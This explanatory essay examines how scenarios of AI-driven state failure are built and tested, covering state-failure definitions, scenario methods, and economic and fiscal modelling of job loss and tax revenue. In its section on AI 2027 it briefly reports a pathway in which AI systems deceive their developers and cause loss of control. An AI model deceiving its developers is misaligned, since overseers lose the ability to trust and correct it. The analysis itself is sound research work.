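# Scenarios of AI-driven state failure: how they are built and how they can be tested

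## What is state failure, and what is a scenario of it?

A scenario of AI-driven state failure describes how the spread of artificial intelligence could leave a government unable to govern, usually over several decades. In a common version, machines take over much of paid work, chips and electricity for AI run short, the world splits into rival blocs, and a state eventually loses the money or authority it needs to function. Judging such a scenario requires political science to define "failure" and forecasting research to help determine what kind of claim the scenario is and what evidence could count against it.

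### When a state has failed

State failure is the collapse of central authority, in which a government no longer controls its territory, raises revenue or provides basic services. The Political Instability Task Force, a research group with funding from the US Central Intelligence Agency, has long tried to define it precisely enough to count cases. *State Failure Problem Set* (Marshall, Gurr and Harff, 2019), the codebook for the group's data, classifies a state as failed when its regime cannot effectively govern at least half of its population and territory, where governing means providing essential services and maintaining a reasonably effective security presence. Many weak governments never reach every province, but that alone does not count as failure. The test does not include revenue, though a government that cannot tax will presumably fail to provide services eventually.

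Marshall and colleagues also grade the loss of authority in each year from 1 to 4. Grade 1 is a change of regime that leaves state institutions largely intact. Grade 2 means the government has lost a limited part of the country, but neither the capital nor the core. Grade 3 means it has lost a substantial part, or the capital and its surroundings. Grade 4 is complete or near-total collapse. An author who writes that "the state collapses" could mean any grade from 2 to 4, which are very different predictions.

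The term "state failure" has been used for a wider class of events than the failure of a state, which still causes confusion. The group began as the State Failure Task Force, and GSDRC's *State Failure Task Force Report* lists four kinds of event that it counted under that name: revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, adverse regime changes, and genocides together with politicides (the mass killing of political opponents). According to the group's own account, reproduced in SourceWatch's *Political Instability Task Force*, its attention had broadened over the years from extreme cases such as Somalia and Zaire to political instability in general. An *instability onset*, the term used here for an event in this wider class, is the start of a civil war, an abrupt loss of democracy or central authority, or a mass killing by the state. Many onsets involve no state failure. Even among adverse regime changes,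 the category that contains state collapse, Marshall and colleagues find a complete or near-complete collapse of authority in only about one-third of cases. Using the frequency of instability as the frequency of state failure therefore greatly overstates how often states fail.

Somalia is the clearest case of state failure. The Political Instability Task Force's *Consolidated Problem Set, Historical State Armed Conflicts and Regime Crises, 1955-2018* dates the collapse of central authority there from January 1991, when Siad Barre's regime fell, to September 2012, when a new central government formed. For most of that period, warlords with clan militias fought over the south and nobody governed the whole country. The war had started in 1988, more than two years before the collapse.

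The same list includes the Soviet Union from August to December 1991. The Baltic republics had declared their sovereignty, Boris Yeltsin used the Russian presidency to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev, Communist hard-liners attempted a coup and failed, and the union dissolved. Goldstone, Bates and colleagues (2010), in *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability*, class this as the contested dissolution of a federated state. They leave out Czechoslovakia's 1993 split because it was negotiated. Moscow's central authority disappeared, as Mogadishu's did, but the republics already had governments, and these took over. Tajikistan slid into a civil war that lasted from 1992 to 1998, but most former Soviet citizens still had a state of some kind. A scenario that ends with "the end of the state" should therefore specify whether another authority takes its place.

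### What state failure is not

A recession is a fall in economic output, and none of the Political Instability Task Force's four event types is economic. A government can keep taxing, policing and paying pensions through a deep slump. But economic collapse can lead to one of these events. When pyramid investment schemes collapsed in Albania, fighting, looting and rioting spread through the capital and the southern half of the country. The Task Force codes the period from March to May 1997 as a revolutionary war. The tension eased somewhat after the president resigned under pressure.

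The data include unrest only if each side mobilises at least 1,000 people, the conflict kills at least 1,000 people in all, and more than 100 people die in at least one year. The violence over Northern Ireland met these criteria, so the list includes an ethnic war in the United Kingdom from 1971 to 1982, although the British state governed throughout.

Coups and democratic decline change who rules, or how, but usually leave the machinery of government intact. The list records Argentina's coup of June 1966 as beginning and ending within a single month. Chile's coup of September 1973 gave General Pinochet a state that still had the capacity to arrest, torture and execute opponents for years afterwards. Turkey after 2014 and Venezuela in 2017 are listed because their leaders concentrated power. The main measure of such changes is a fall of six or more points within three years on the Polity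 index, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy), so it can miss a slower decline. An authoritarian takeover may be as bad as state failure, or worse, for the people who live through it, but it tends to leave the government with more control.

The Task Force has no category for a merger of state and company power. Suppose a government hands tax collection, welfare payments and much of its policing to AI systems that one company owns and runs. Services continue and the territory stays under control, so by the half-the-country test the state has not failed. That is less clear if the company can refuse the government's orders, because the government may then no longer be the one governing. A revolution would count as an adverse regime change, because the old authority collapses before the new one takes over. A quiet transfer by contract involves no such collapse, so an author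 whose scenario ends this way should describe it as a separate outcome.

### Scenario, forecast, projection

Writers on the future use these three words loosely. *Defining scenario* (2018) notes that scholars who study the method admit to considerable confusion over the term "scenario". Climate science has had to define its terms more strictly, and its definitions also work well for state failure.

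*Annex VII*, a glossary from the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), defines a scenario as a plausible account of the course the future could take, built on assumptions about the main causes of change that fit together without contradiction. It adds that scenarios are neither predictions nor forecasts. A *pathway* is a scenario set out as a sequence of causal steps, usually dated, that ends in a stated outcome. A forecast estimates what will happen, usually in probabilities, as the *Reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* from California's utilities regulator (CPUC) notes for climate. A projection works out what follows if certain assumptions hold, the simplest being that a present trend continues.

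If an imaginary country's income from wage taxes shrinks by 2 per cent a year, it will be about 18 per cent lower after ten years. This is a projection, and it is correct whether or not the income ever shrinks. "There is a 15 per cent chance of a fall that large within ten years" is a forecast. A scenario describes how the fall might come about and what might follow: firms replace staff with AI, the treasury borrows, lenders refuse to lend more, and police and teachers go unpaid. None of the three establishes either of the others, so a vivid scenario is no reason to raise the 15 per cent estimate, and extrapolating the trend does not show that lenders will refuse.

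Most published pathways from AI to social breakdown are scenarios in this sense, though readers often take them for forecasts.

### Consistent, plausible, probable

The weakest standard a scenario can meet is internal consistency, meaning that no part contradicts another. It is weak because a consistent scenario can still be absurd, but a scenario that fails it has a probability of zero. For example, a scenario contradicts itself if AI does nearly all the work in a country with no access to computing power, unless the shortage comes later or foreign data centres do the work.

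To be plausible, a scenario's events must also fit what people know about how the world works. Its probability is a number that measures how likely those events are. A plausible scenario can have a one per cent chance of happening.

Scenario planners have argued for years over whether to use probability. One influential school, Intuitive Logics, asks planners for outcomes that are extreme "yet still plausible", because it holds that probabilities keep planners from imagining outcomes unlike past events. *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* traces the history of both terms and rejects the idea that planners must choose between them. The school's concern has some force for AI-driven state failure, since there is no record of states that failed because of AI.

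In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) tested whether the word "plausible" frees people's thinking. They showed 264 people with university-level qualifications diagrams of causes affecting Covid-19 deaths in England and British house prices, along with the current figure for each. Participants then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. One group was asked for "plausible" values, another for "probable" ones and a third for "surprising" ones. The plausible and probable ranges did not differ significantly for Covid deaths. The abstract reports no difference between the two words, but the results show a small one for house prices, about a quarter of a standard deviation. "Surprising" produced wider ranges on both topics.

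These were online volunteers estimating single numbers, not professional planners judging a story that runs for decades, so the result is only limited evidence of how planners read scenarios. Still, it suggests that when an author calls state failure plausible, meaning only that nothing known rules it out, some readers may think it is likely. Authors can avoid this by giving a probability or by saying that they don't have one.

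An unlikely scenario can still be worth studying if the harm it describes is large enough. The IPCC's *Annex I Glossary* calls such cases "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes". The size of the harm is a good reason to study AI-driven state failure, but it does not show that AI will cause it.

### Three drivers

*Displacement* is the loss of paid human work to machines, whether or not the workers find other jobs. US employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, according to the latest monthly figures from the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). Employers attributed 28 per cent of these cuts to AI, according to *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (Inland News Today, 2026). The article also reports that announced cuts from January to November were 41 per cent lower than the year before, and that unemployment was 4.1 per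 cent in October.

The 28 per cent figure is based on the reasons employers give, and a company may prefer to blame automation rather than admit weak sales. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) has a headline saying that the labour data "isn't buying it". But low unemployment does not refute displacement, because a worker who loses a job to software and finds another still counts as displaced. Low unemployment is relevant to whether displacement on this scale puts any strain on a state.

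*Compute scarcity* is a shortage of chips, data centres or electricity for AI, or a country's lack of access to them. A country can lack access even when world supply is ample, for example because other countries restrict exports to it. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has revised the rules several times since.

*Geopolitical fracture* is the division of the world into blocs that restrict trade, technology and finance between them. For example, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the European Union cut several Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange payments across borders. A tariff dispute between two countries is much too limited to count as fracture. The American chip rules are evidence of both fracture and compute scarcity, so an author who treats the two drivers as independent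 may count them twice.

### Testing a claim that ends decades away

A *base rate* is how often an event has happened among comparable cases. Goldstone and colleagues found that instability began in about 1.9 per cent of country-years between 1955 and 2003. The *reference class* is the set of past cases chosen as comparable, and the choice can decide the answer. To find out what precedes instability, Goldstone and colleagues matched each onset with three stable countries from the same region and period. For an onset in sub-Saharan Africa in 1969, they used three countries in that region that had been stable from 1965 to 1971. A random worldwide sample would have included too many North American and European cases. A forecaster estimating how likely AI is to make a rich democracy fail must also choose a reference class, but has fewer failures to learn from.

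A *conditional probability* is the probability of one event given that another has happened, written P(B | A). "State failure is 30 per cent likely if wage-tax revenue halves" gives a conditional probability, but not the probability that revenue will halve. A *signpost* is an observable event or measurement, with a threshold and a date fixed beforehand, that makes a pathway more or less likely. An example is "Wage-tax revenue in the official accounts for 2031 will be at least 10 per cent below its 2026 level". "AI will hurt employment" is too vague because it has no threshold or date.

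Signposts matter because a scenario's outcome may not be known for decades. Goldstone and colleagues built a model that forecasts instability two years ahead, so its users can learn from their mistakes every couple of years. Someone who predicts in 2026 that a state will fail by 2055 may wait 29 years to find out whether they were right, too late to correct the reasoning or act on it. Even then, the outcome would be weak evidence of how good the forecast was, since a state's survival is consistent with both a 5 per cent and a 40 per cent chance of failure.

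The definition of state failure may also change over time. Marshall and colleagues record that a revision in 2001 substantially changed which cases the Task Force's data contained, and that the group reworded its description of collapsed authority in 2009. The edition published by the Center for Systemic Peace stops at 2018. Someone making a forecast about the 2050s has to specify now which definition will apply, and can't be sure that anyone will still be keeping the record.

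The intermediate steps can be checked long before a pathway's end date. If a pathway requires heavy job displacement by the early 2030s and falling public revenue soon after, the failure of either to occur is evidence against the whole pathway. Their occurrence is weaker evidence for it than it may seem, because countries that lose a great deal of paid work but keep functioning would also pass the first check. It is more informative to test the links between the steps, namely whether revenue falls where displacement is heavy, and whether governments that lose revenue in this way then lose control.

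## How do authors write a pathway from AI to state failure?

Authors have to choose the steps of a pathway before anyone can test the links between them. They use several methods, and the method largely determines which steps they argue for and which they assume.

### Closing off the escapes

The American sociologist Randall Collins (2010) argues by elimination in *Technological Displacement and Capitalist Crises*, the text of an address he gave in June 2009. He starts from Marx and Engels's prediction in the 1840s that machines would replace workers, workers without wages couldn't buy what the machines produced, and capitalism would break down. He says this hadn't happened in 160 years because capitalism had five ways out, and he argues that all five are now closing.

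1. New technology creates new jobs. As machines replaced manual workers, office and professional work expanded. Computers now automate that work too, which Collins calls communicative labour. He thinks economists who expect new jobs to make up for the lost ones are extending a past trend, and that nobody has given a good theoretical reason why the numbers should match. Machines took about 120 years to destroy the working-class labour force, and he expects the middle class to go much faster.
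2. Markets spread to new regions. This ends when every region belongs to the world market. Meanwhile, the internet lets office workers in India compete for jobs in rich countries, so the spread of markets now undercuts middle-class pay.
3. People live off finance, as investors or as employees of financial firms. But investors need money to start with, and most people get it from the salaries and savings that displacement would take away. Crashes ruin small investors, and the gains go mostly to the largest players. Financial firms also automate, as banks did when online banking replaced tellers.
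4. Governments hire people or spend money to create work. Most of the jobs they create directly are administrative, which is the kind that computers take over. Armies are getting smaller and more technical, and public works need fewer workers as construction automates. Laws that shorten the working week or protect jobs help people who already have one and shut out the young.
5. Education expands. As degrees lose value, students stay on to earn higher ones, which keeps them out of the labour market. Their subsidised loans and their teachers' salaries amount to a hidden welfare state. But governments or squeezed families have to pay for it, and software may replace the teachers.

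Collins's argument by elimination works only if his list of exits is complete and every exit is closed. On the first exit, he shows that new jobs aren't guaranteed, but not that they won't come. On the third, he admits that he can't yet prove that large investors will drive out small ones. The fourth looks the least closed, since he concedes that policy could in principle do anything if the political will existed. For example, a government could tax the owners of the machines and pay everyone else. He also considers the exits mostly one at a time, although several partial ones might be enough together.

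Collins did not expect the full crisis before about 2029, 20 years after his address, but he thought people should be surprised if it had not come by the second half of the century. Low unemployment in 2026 is therefore not yet evidence against his prediction.

Collins predicts the crisis of an economic system and treats the breakdown of a state separately. To explain state breakdown, he draws on historical sociologists such as Jack Goldstone, who also led the work on the instability model, and Theda Skocpol. In their account, a state breaks down when it can't pay its bills, above all the wages of its soldiers and police, and its elites split over what to do. Collins writes that virtually all known revolutions began with a breakdown of government, usually without a major crisis in the wider economy. Revolutions could therefore occur in countries with relatively little displacement. He compares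 a general anti-capitalist revolution to rolling sixes on five dice at once, with displacement as only one of the dice. Even that revolution would replace one regime with another, which need not involve a lasting loss of central authority.

### A report from the future

Citrini Research published *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* on 22 February 2026 in the form of a memo dated 30 June 2028. According to Desmarais in *AI doomsday?*, the memo's authors are James van Geelen, chief executive of the American investment research firm Citrini, and Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur. They look back on an imagined crisis that has pushed US unemployment to 10.2 per cent and left the S&P 500 share index 38 per cent below its October 2026 peak.

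A loop drives the crisis. AI improves, so firms lay off office staff and spend some of the savings on more AI. People who lose good salaries spend less. Firms that sell to them lose revenue, cut more staff to protect their margins and buy still more AI. Citrini argues that falling sales don't slow the loop by making firms invest less, because AI replaces an existing running cost. A firm that used to spend $100 million a year on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. Its AI budget has quadrupled while its total spending on the two has fallen from $105 million to $90 million, so weak sales give it a reason to buy more AI.

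The damage spreads to finance because lenders had counted on those salaries, and on the revenue of software companies whose customers can now build their own tools. Software companies default on their loans, many of which life insurers hold, and even mortgages to borrowers with excellent credit start to look doubtful. By early 2028, federal receipts are 12 per cent below official projections, since the United States relies heavily on taxing wages. The *labour share*, the part of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital, has dropped from 56 per cent in 2024 to 46 per cent.

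The memo's scenario ends well short of state failure. In June 2028, politicians are arguing over payments to displaced workers and a tax on AI computation, and demonstrators have blockaded the offices of two AI companies for three weeks. Citrini states that the United States won't default, because it prints the currency it borrows in. Governments without that power are under more strain. Investors begin to price in some risk of default by US states that depend on income tax, and India, whose software exporters are losing their contracts, begins preliminary talks with the International Monetary Fund.

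The memo's form makes it more persuasive. A narrator looking back from 2028 has no reason to dwell on laws that might have passed in 2027, so the memo leaves out the points where events could have gone differently. Invented news headlines, some under the names of Bloomberg and Moody's, make the events feel like history. Van Geelen and Shah do call the piece "a scenario, not a prediction", and they close by saying that some of it certainly won't happen. They also usefully include many dates and figures, so readers can check the story as each date arrives.

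The memo appeared on a Sunday, and US shares fell sharply the next day. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, reports that IBM lost 13 per cent, its worst day since 2000, and that American Express, KKR and Blackstone, all named in the memo, also fell. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this might be the first market dip partly caused by "a self-published work of fiction". The word "partly" is justified, because Small also mentions uncertainty over trade policy. Digital Today notes that the AI company Anthropic had just advertised its coding tool as a way to modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers. That may explain much of IBM's fall. The fall in share prices shows that investors were worried, but it is poor evidence that the loop exists.

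The most detailed reply is *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), from the trading firm Citadel Securities. In it, the strategist Frank Flight lists what a lasting collapse in demand would require: much faster adoption of AI, near-total replacement of labour, no response from government, hardly any new investment to absorb the profits, and computing power that expands without limit. He thinks the last condition would fail first for some tasks, because rapid automation would raise demand for computing power, and therefore its price, until people became cheaper than machines. If he is right, this rise in price would slow the loop, an effect that Citrini left out.

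Flight's other objections are weaker. He argues that output can't keep rising while total demand collapses, because national accounts count every sale as someone's purchase. That counts against the memo's "Ghost GDP", output that supposedly never circulates through the economy. But Citrini also has spending on data centres holding up and real GDP falling by mid-2027, so the objection leaves much of the scenario intact. Flight also points out that advertised jobs for software engineers had risen by 11 per cent in a year. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, says this contradicts Citrini's claim that such jobs were already collapsing. But in the memo, software postings fall sharply only in November and December 2026, so figures from early that year could not refute it.

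Opinion outside Citadel was mixed. Lichtenberg places the economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong among the critics, but Armstrong later conceded that the "Engels' pause" might help Citrini's case. During this period, in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries, British output per person grew while wages stagnated. The precedent supports the claim that workers can miss out on growth for a long time, but not the claim that demand would collapse, since output grew throughout.

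### A staged timeline

*Three Futures*, by the American policy group New Consensus, takes a similar loop much further. It bases its timeline on simulations of the US economy with more than 100 parameters. The future it calls the "AI Apocalypse" has the following stages.

| Years | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | AI permanently replaces the first 6 per cent of workers |
| 3–5 | The total reaches 25 per cent, and spending drops sharply |
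| 5–7 | Lower spending causes further layoffs |
| 7–10 | Total job loss reaches 40–50 per cent, with no recovery |
| 10–15 | Tax revenue and borrowing run out, and printing money causes inflation |
| After 15 | Basic services break down and the country fragments into regions |

Unemployment jumps from 40–50 per cent to a final 68 per cent late in the scenario, when the government has to stop spending and the layoffs resume. By the end, GDP has fallen by 75 per cent and the United States "ceases to exist" as a functioning nation-state, which would meet any of the definitions of state failure.

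The authors call these explorations, not predictions. The timeline also depends on the government using only its normal tools, such as unemployment benefits, stimulus and retraining. In the New Consensus article *Why Capitalism Can't Survive AI, Part 2*, Exley explains why he expects those tools to fail. Stimulus works by convincing businesses that customers will return, so they keep their staff in the meantime. During Covid-19, most people believed the crisis would end. But if everyone can see that the lost jobs are gone for good, he argues, firms won't hire and workers won't spend, however much money the government sends out.

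This explains why stimulus might create few jobs, but not why it would fail to keep people fed. Households with no prospect of work would still spend much of a government cheque on food and rent. New Consensus and Citrini disagree about whether the state can keep sending cheques. Both have the government paying out more while it collects less. Citrini gives the power to print dollars as a reason the United States won't default, while New Consensus expects the printing to end in hyperinflation. The second half of its timeline, including the failed state, depends on that expectation.

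The size of the loop is also uncertain. In *Three Futures*, AI eliminates 25 per cent of jobs and lower spending eliminates another 10 to 25 per cent, so total losses are 1.4 to 2 times the direct ones. Exley writes that a direct loss of 5 per cent could become 15 or 20 per cent or more, at least three or four times the direct loss. The two calculations start from shocks of different sizes, but the gap is large for documents from the same group. The simulator is still in development, so outsiders can't yet vary the assumptions to see which ones produce the collapse.

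### Combining uncertainties

A single timeline describes one course of events, while classical scenario planning uses two axes to produce four. Planners choose the two uncertainties that seem to matter most, define two extremes for each, and write a story for each of the four combinations. For state failure, the axes might be how much paid work AI removes and whether the country can still buy foreign computing power. The method is quick and easy to explain, but planners make their assumptions about everything else, such as tax policy, within the stories, where readers are less likely to notice them.

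*Morphological analysis* handles more uncertainties. Its users list the parameters, give each a few possible values, form every combination and remove those that make no sense. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, used it for the scenarios in *The future of AI*. The team began with 25 parameters that might change important policy decisions and cut them to nine that were as independent of each other as possible. They turned each into a yes-or-no question, for example whether AI can speed up AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the EU, have signed a binding agreement that restricts advanced models.

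Nine such questions give 2⁹, or 512, combinations. CFG removed the unsuitable ones by looking at two or three answers at a time. For example, the team judged that the United States and China would not enter an all-out AI race unless AI could automate AI research. That rule alone removes 128 combinations, a quarter of the total. The team then grouped the rest into about ten storylines and revised them until April 2025 with feedback from 20 experts. It split the arms race storyline in two because reviewers thought a long rivalry was possible without open war. The published set has five scenarios with two endings each, arranged by how fast AI advances and how many developers control it.

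CFG decided against giving probabilities for its scenarios. The team left out some combinations because they were less useful to policymakers. For example, it excluded the combination of powerful open models and no large-scale misuse, and said this was not because it was unlikely. Readers therefore can't estimate the chance of a grim future by counting how many of the ten endings are grim.

None of the nine parameters concerns a government's ability to tax, pay or police. CFG also left out job loss, reasoning that it depends largely on how autonomous AI becomes. These omissions are reasonable for a study of AI development, but they mean that no combination of parameters represents state failure, so it can appear only in the narratives. In the ending "Silicon blackmail", American AI firms pause operations across the EU during a dispute over regulation. Europe struggles to keep essential digital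 services running, and its governments are badly weakened but continue to govern.

### Forward from the present, back from the end

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* forward from the present, one period at a time. They began with the period up to mid-2025 and continued, each period following from the one before, until they reached an ending. They then discarded the draft and repeated the process. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play the main actors in a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people.

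Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't trying to reach any particular ending, which protects them against the common fault of choosing each event because the ending needs it. This applies only to the first ending, since they wrote the second to show a more hopeful outcome as well. Errors can still build up, because each period takes the one before it as given. They regard their account of 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the rest, because for those years they could mostly extend existing trends in computing power and test scores. From 2027, AI speeds up AI research in the story, and those trends stop being a reliable guide.

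AI 2027 describes its scenario as a best guess and its aim as predictive accuracy, so it is closer to a forecast than the other documents are. Its title is easy to misread. When it was published, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to match people in every area, but they thought a later date more likely than not.

Job losses play a small part in *AI 2027*. In late 2026, AI takes some jobs and creates others, the stock market has risen by 30 per cent in a year, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. A state might well disappear later in the scenario, but the cause would be AI systems that deceive their developers rather than lost tax revenue. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the Windows on Theory blog, accordingly classifies the scenario as loss of control to AI.

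The essay itself works in the opposite direction. It starts from the premise that by about 2030 the arrival of human-level AI has gone very badly, and works back to ways this could have happened. Planners call this *backcasting*, and more often apply it to a future they want, such as an economy without carbon emissions. The author thinks a good outcome is more likely than not, and guesses that a bad one would probably come from many moderate problems at once, a "hot mess".

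His example links all three drivers in an unusual order. Voters blame AI for heavy job losses and turn against it, so companies build fewer data centres and computing power runs short. In most accounts, automation instead uses up computing power that is already scarce. Terrorists then use AI in an attack, and a panicked US government keeps new models for its own security work and for research inside the AI companies. China begins a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and is tempted to strike first, and the story ends there, before any state has failed.

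Backcasting makes it easy to see what an outcome requires, but it is a bad way to judge how likely the outcome is, because an author who already knows the ending can nearly always find a route to it.

### A worked pathway

Among these documents, only *Three Futures* follows lost work and lost revenue all the way to a failed state. It does so for the United States, which is unusually well protected because it prints the dollar and is home to many of the leading AI companies. The *worked pathway* used in the calculations below concerns an invented country with neither advantage. It is a rich, mid-sized democracy that imports nearly all its computing power, either by buying chips or by renting cloud services from foreign data centres. It shares a currency with its neighbours, so it can't print money to pay its bills.

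The pathway is an example of backcasting, not a forecast. The ending was chosen first, then the steps needed to reach it. The pathway comes true only if all six steps happen in order, each by its stated date. Falls are measured from 2026.

1. By 2032, AI removes 15 per cent of paid cognitive jobs, and the loss lasts. The actors are employers. Each cuts office staff because a firm that keeps them while its rivals don't will have higher costs. Some of the displaced find other work, usually for less pay, but new cognitive jobs don't fill the gap. The step fails if they do, if AI proves too unreliable to work without close supervision, or if computing power becomes so expensive that people are cheaper.

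2. By 2036, labour-tax receipts are down by a quarter relative to GDP, and no other tax replaces them. Parliament is the actor here, mainly through what it doesn't do. Income moves from wages to profits, and foreign AI suppliers book many of those profits abroad. The job losses in step 1 are too small to do this alone. Suppose cognitive workers paid all of the country's labour tax, in equal amounts, and GDP grew by 10 per cent while everyone else's pay stood still. Receipts relative to GDP would fall by only 23 per cent. Pay must therefore fall as well, or the job losses must continue after 2032. A new tax on profits, consumption or AI computation could stop this step, provided the country can reach the money.

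3. By 2038, a rival bloc restricts the country's chips and cloud services. A foreign government gives the order, perhaps in a dispute over trade or alliances, and its companies carry it out. Firms and public offices that have come to rely on foreign AI work more slowly and at higher cost, which reduces tax revenue further. Suppliers in a friendly bloc could fill the gap, and so could freely available models running on chips the country already owns. The dispute might also end quickly, since the suppliers lose sales as well. There is a risk of contradiction here. If AI became unavailable or very expensive, firms would need people again, and step 1 would start to reverse. The restriction has to be severe enough to damage the economy but too mild to make rehiring worthwhile, which is a narrow range.

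4. By 2043, the state defaults, or pays salaries and pensions late for a year. The finance ministry and its lenders are the main actors. The ministry borrows to cover lower revenue and higher benefits, lenders ask for more interest as the debt grows, and at some point they stop lending. The government could still raise taxes or cut spending early enough to reassure them. Failing that, the currency union's central bank could buy its debt, or the International Monetary Fund could lend to it.

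5. By 2048, some police, army units or regions stop obeying the centre. Commanders and regional leaders make this decision. The mechanism is the one Collins takes from the study of revolutions: unpaid security forces and a divided elite. A prosperous region might decide to keep the taxes it collects, and unpaid officers might accept wages from it. A government can prevent much of this by paying soldiers and police before anyone else. Late pay may also not be enough if the main parties agree on how to handle the crisis.

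6. By 2055, central authority collapses, judged by the half-the-country test. The actors are the centre and the regional or armed groups competing with it. Each defection leaves the government with less revenue and fewer people to enforce its orders, which makes the next defection safer. Neighbouring countries could intervene, or the regions could settle for more autonomy. A coup or a negotiated partition might also end the old order without causing state failure.

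The hardest thing to explain is why nobody changes course. Eleven years and several elections pass between the job losses and the missed payments. Flight expects democracies facing mass displacement to change their taxes and regulations before the worst happens. The *Windows on Theory* essay argues similarly that fear and dislike of AI unite voters of both main American parties, so a government that still answers to voters will have to respond if most of them suffer. Exley replies that a divided legislature can argue for years over whether the problem is real, and then do too little. In the invented country, much of the new income also belongs to foreign companies, whose home governments may retaliate if the country tries to tax them. These obstacles make a late or inadequate response believable, but the pathway needs the response to remain inadequate under successive governments, even after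 the state has started to miss its payments.

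## How could lost work, scarce computing power and geopolitical fracture weaken a state?

Lost jobs can bring down a government only if they cost it money and people stop obeying it because of the shortage. Scarce chips or hostile blocs make recovery harder. Economists have worked out the link from jobs to government money in some detail, so it is the easiest one to check.

### From lost work to lost revenue

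*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates how AI could affect the US economy by 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of Anthropic, published the paper, though the views are the authors' own. In its model, the economy is a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever costs less. AI affects only cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), which employ 62 per cent of US workers.

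The results depend mainly on what share of work AI can do, how widely employers use it for that work, how much it raises productivity there, and how often it replaces workers instead of helping them. Multiplying the first two gives the share of all work done with AI, which Korinek and colleagues put at 0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4 per cent, in mid-2026. By 2030 it reaches 4 per cent in their modest scenario, 12 per cent in the substantial one and 30 per cent in the extreme one.

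That 30 per cent is nearly half of today's cognitive work. In the extreme scenario, AI more than doubles productivity on that work and replaces the worker in 90 per cent of cases, and no new cognitive tasks replace the lost ones. In the modest scenario, one new task appears for every two that AI automates, roughly the US rate between 1987 and 2017. Wages in cognitive jobs also adjust slowly, so firms lay off workers, who struggle to move into other occupations. The results for early 2030 are as follows.

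| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wages compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other wages compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
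| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, workers as a group get a smaller share of a larger economy and earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60), so owners of capital get the whole gain.

Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities, and their extreme scenario is far from what most specialists expect. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a survey of economists and AI experts. Even assuming extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, they predicted annual growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050, with 55 per cent of adults in the labour force. Only 5.2 per cent of the variance in their answers came from disagreement about AI's capabilities. They disagreed mostly about how a given level of AI would affect the economy, which better AI benchmarks won't settle.

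Outcomes could be worse than in the extreme scenario, because the model leaves out politics, financial crises, robots and the loop of layoffs and falling spending in Citrini's memo. Robots, for example, could take the manual jobs that displaced office workers move into. Unemployment can also understate the damage. When Korinek and colleagues let cognitive wages adjust at once, unemployment among cognitive workers in the extreme scenario is only 2.6 per cent, but those workers' wages end up 42 per cent lower than without AI.

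For a treasury, the labour share matters because most governments tax wages more heavily than profits. Suppose a government takes 30 per cent of labour income and 15 per cent of capital income. These rates are illustrative, though 15 per cent is also the figure that Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, use for US capital income from AI, after an allowance for tax evasion. If *s* is the labour share, revenue as a share of GDP is

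0.30*s* + 0.15(1 − *s*).

Each percentage point of GDP that moves from wages to profits therefore costs the government 0.15 points of GDP in revenue. With a labour share of 60 per cent, it collects 18 per cent of GDP from labour and 6 per cent from capital, or 24 per cent in all. With a labour share of 45 per cent, it collects 13.5 per cent from labour and 8.25 per cent from capital, or 21.75 per cent in all. If companies book the extra 15 points of capital income abroad and pay no tax on it at home, the total falls to 19.5 per cent.

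In this example, labour tax revenue falls by a quarter, from 18 to 13.5 per cent of GDP, which is the loss that step 2 of the worked pathway requires by 2036. The extreme scenario reaches that loss by 2030. But step 2 also requires that no other tax fills the gap, and in this example the existing tax on capital makes up half the loss unless the profits leave the country.

Korinek and Lockwood explain in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that rich countries rely on taxing labour, so their tax base may shrink just as more people need help.

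### Who gets the growth

A government's revenue can grow even as it falls as a share of GDP. In the extreme scenario, GDP is 32 per cent larger than without AI. If the government can tax the extra profits, it collects 21.75 per cent of GDP, which is about 20 per cent more money than the 24 per cent it would collect without AI. If it can't, it collects 19.5 per cent, which is still about 8 per cent more. To keep revenue at its level without AI, GDP would need to be about 10 per cent higher in the first case and about 23 per cent higher in the second.

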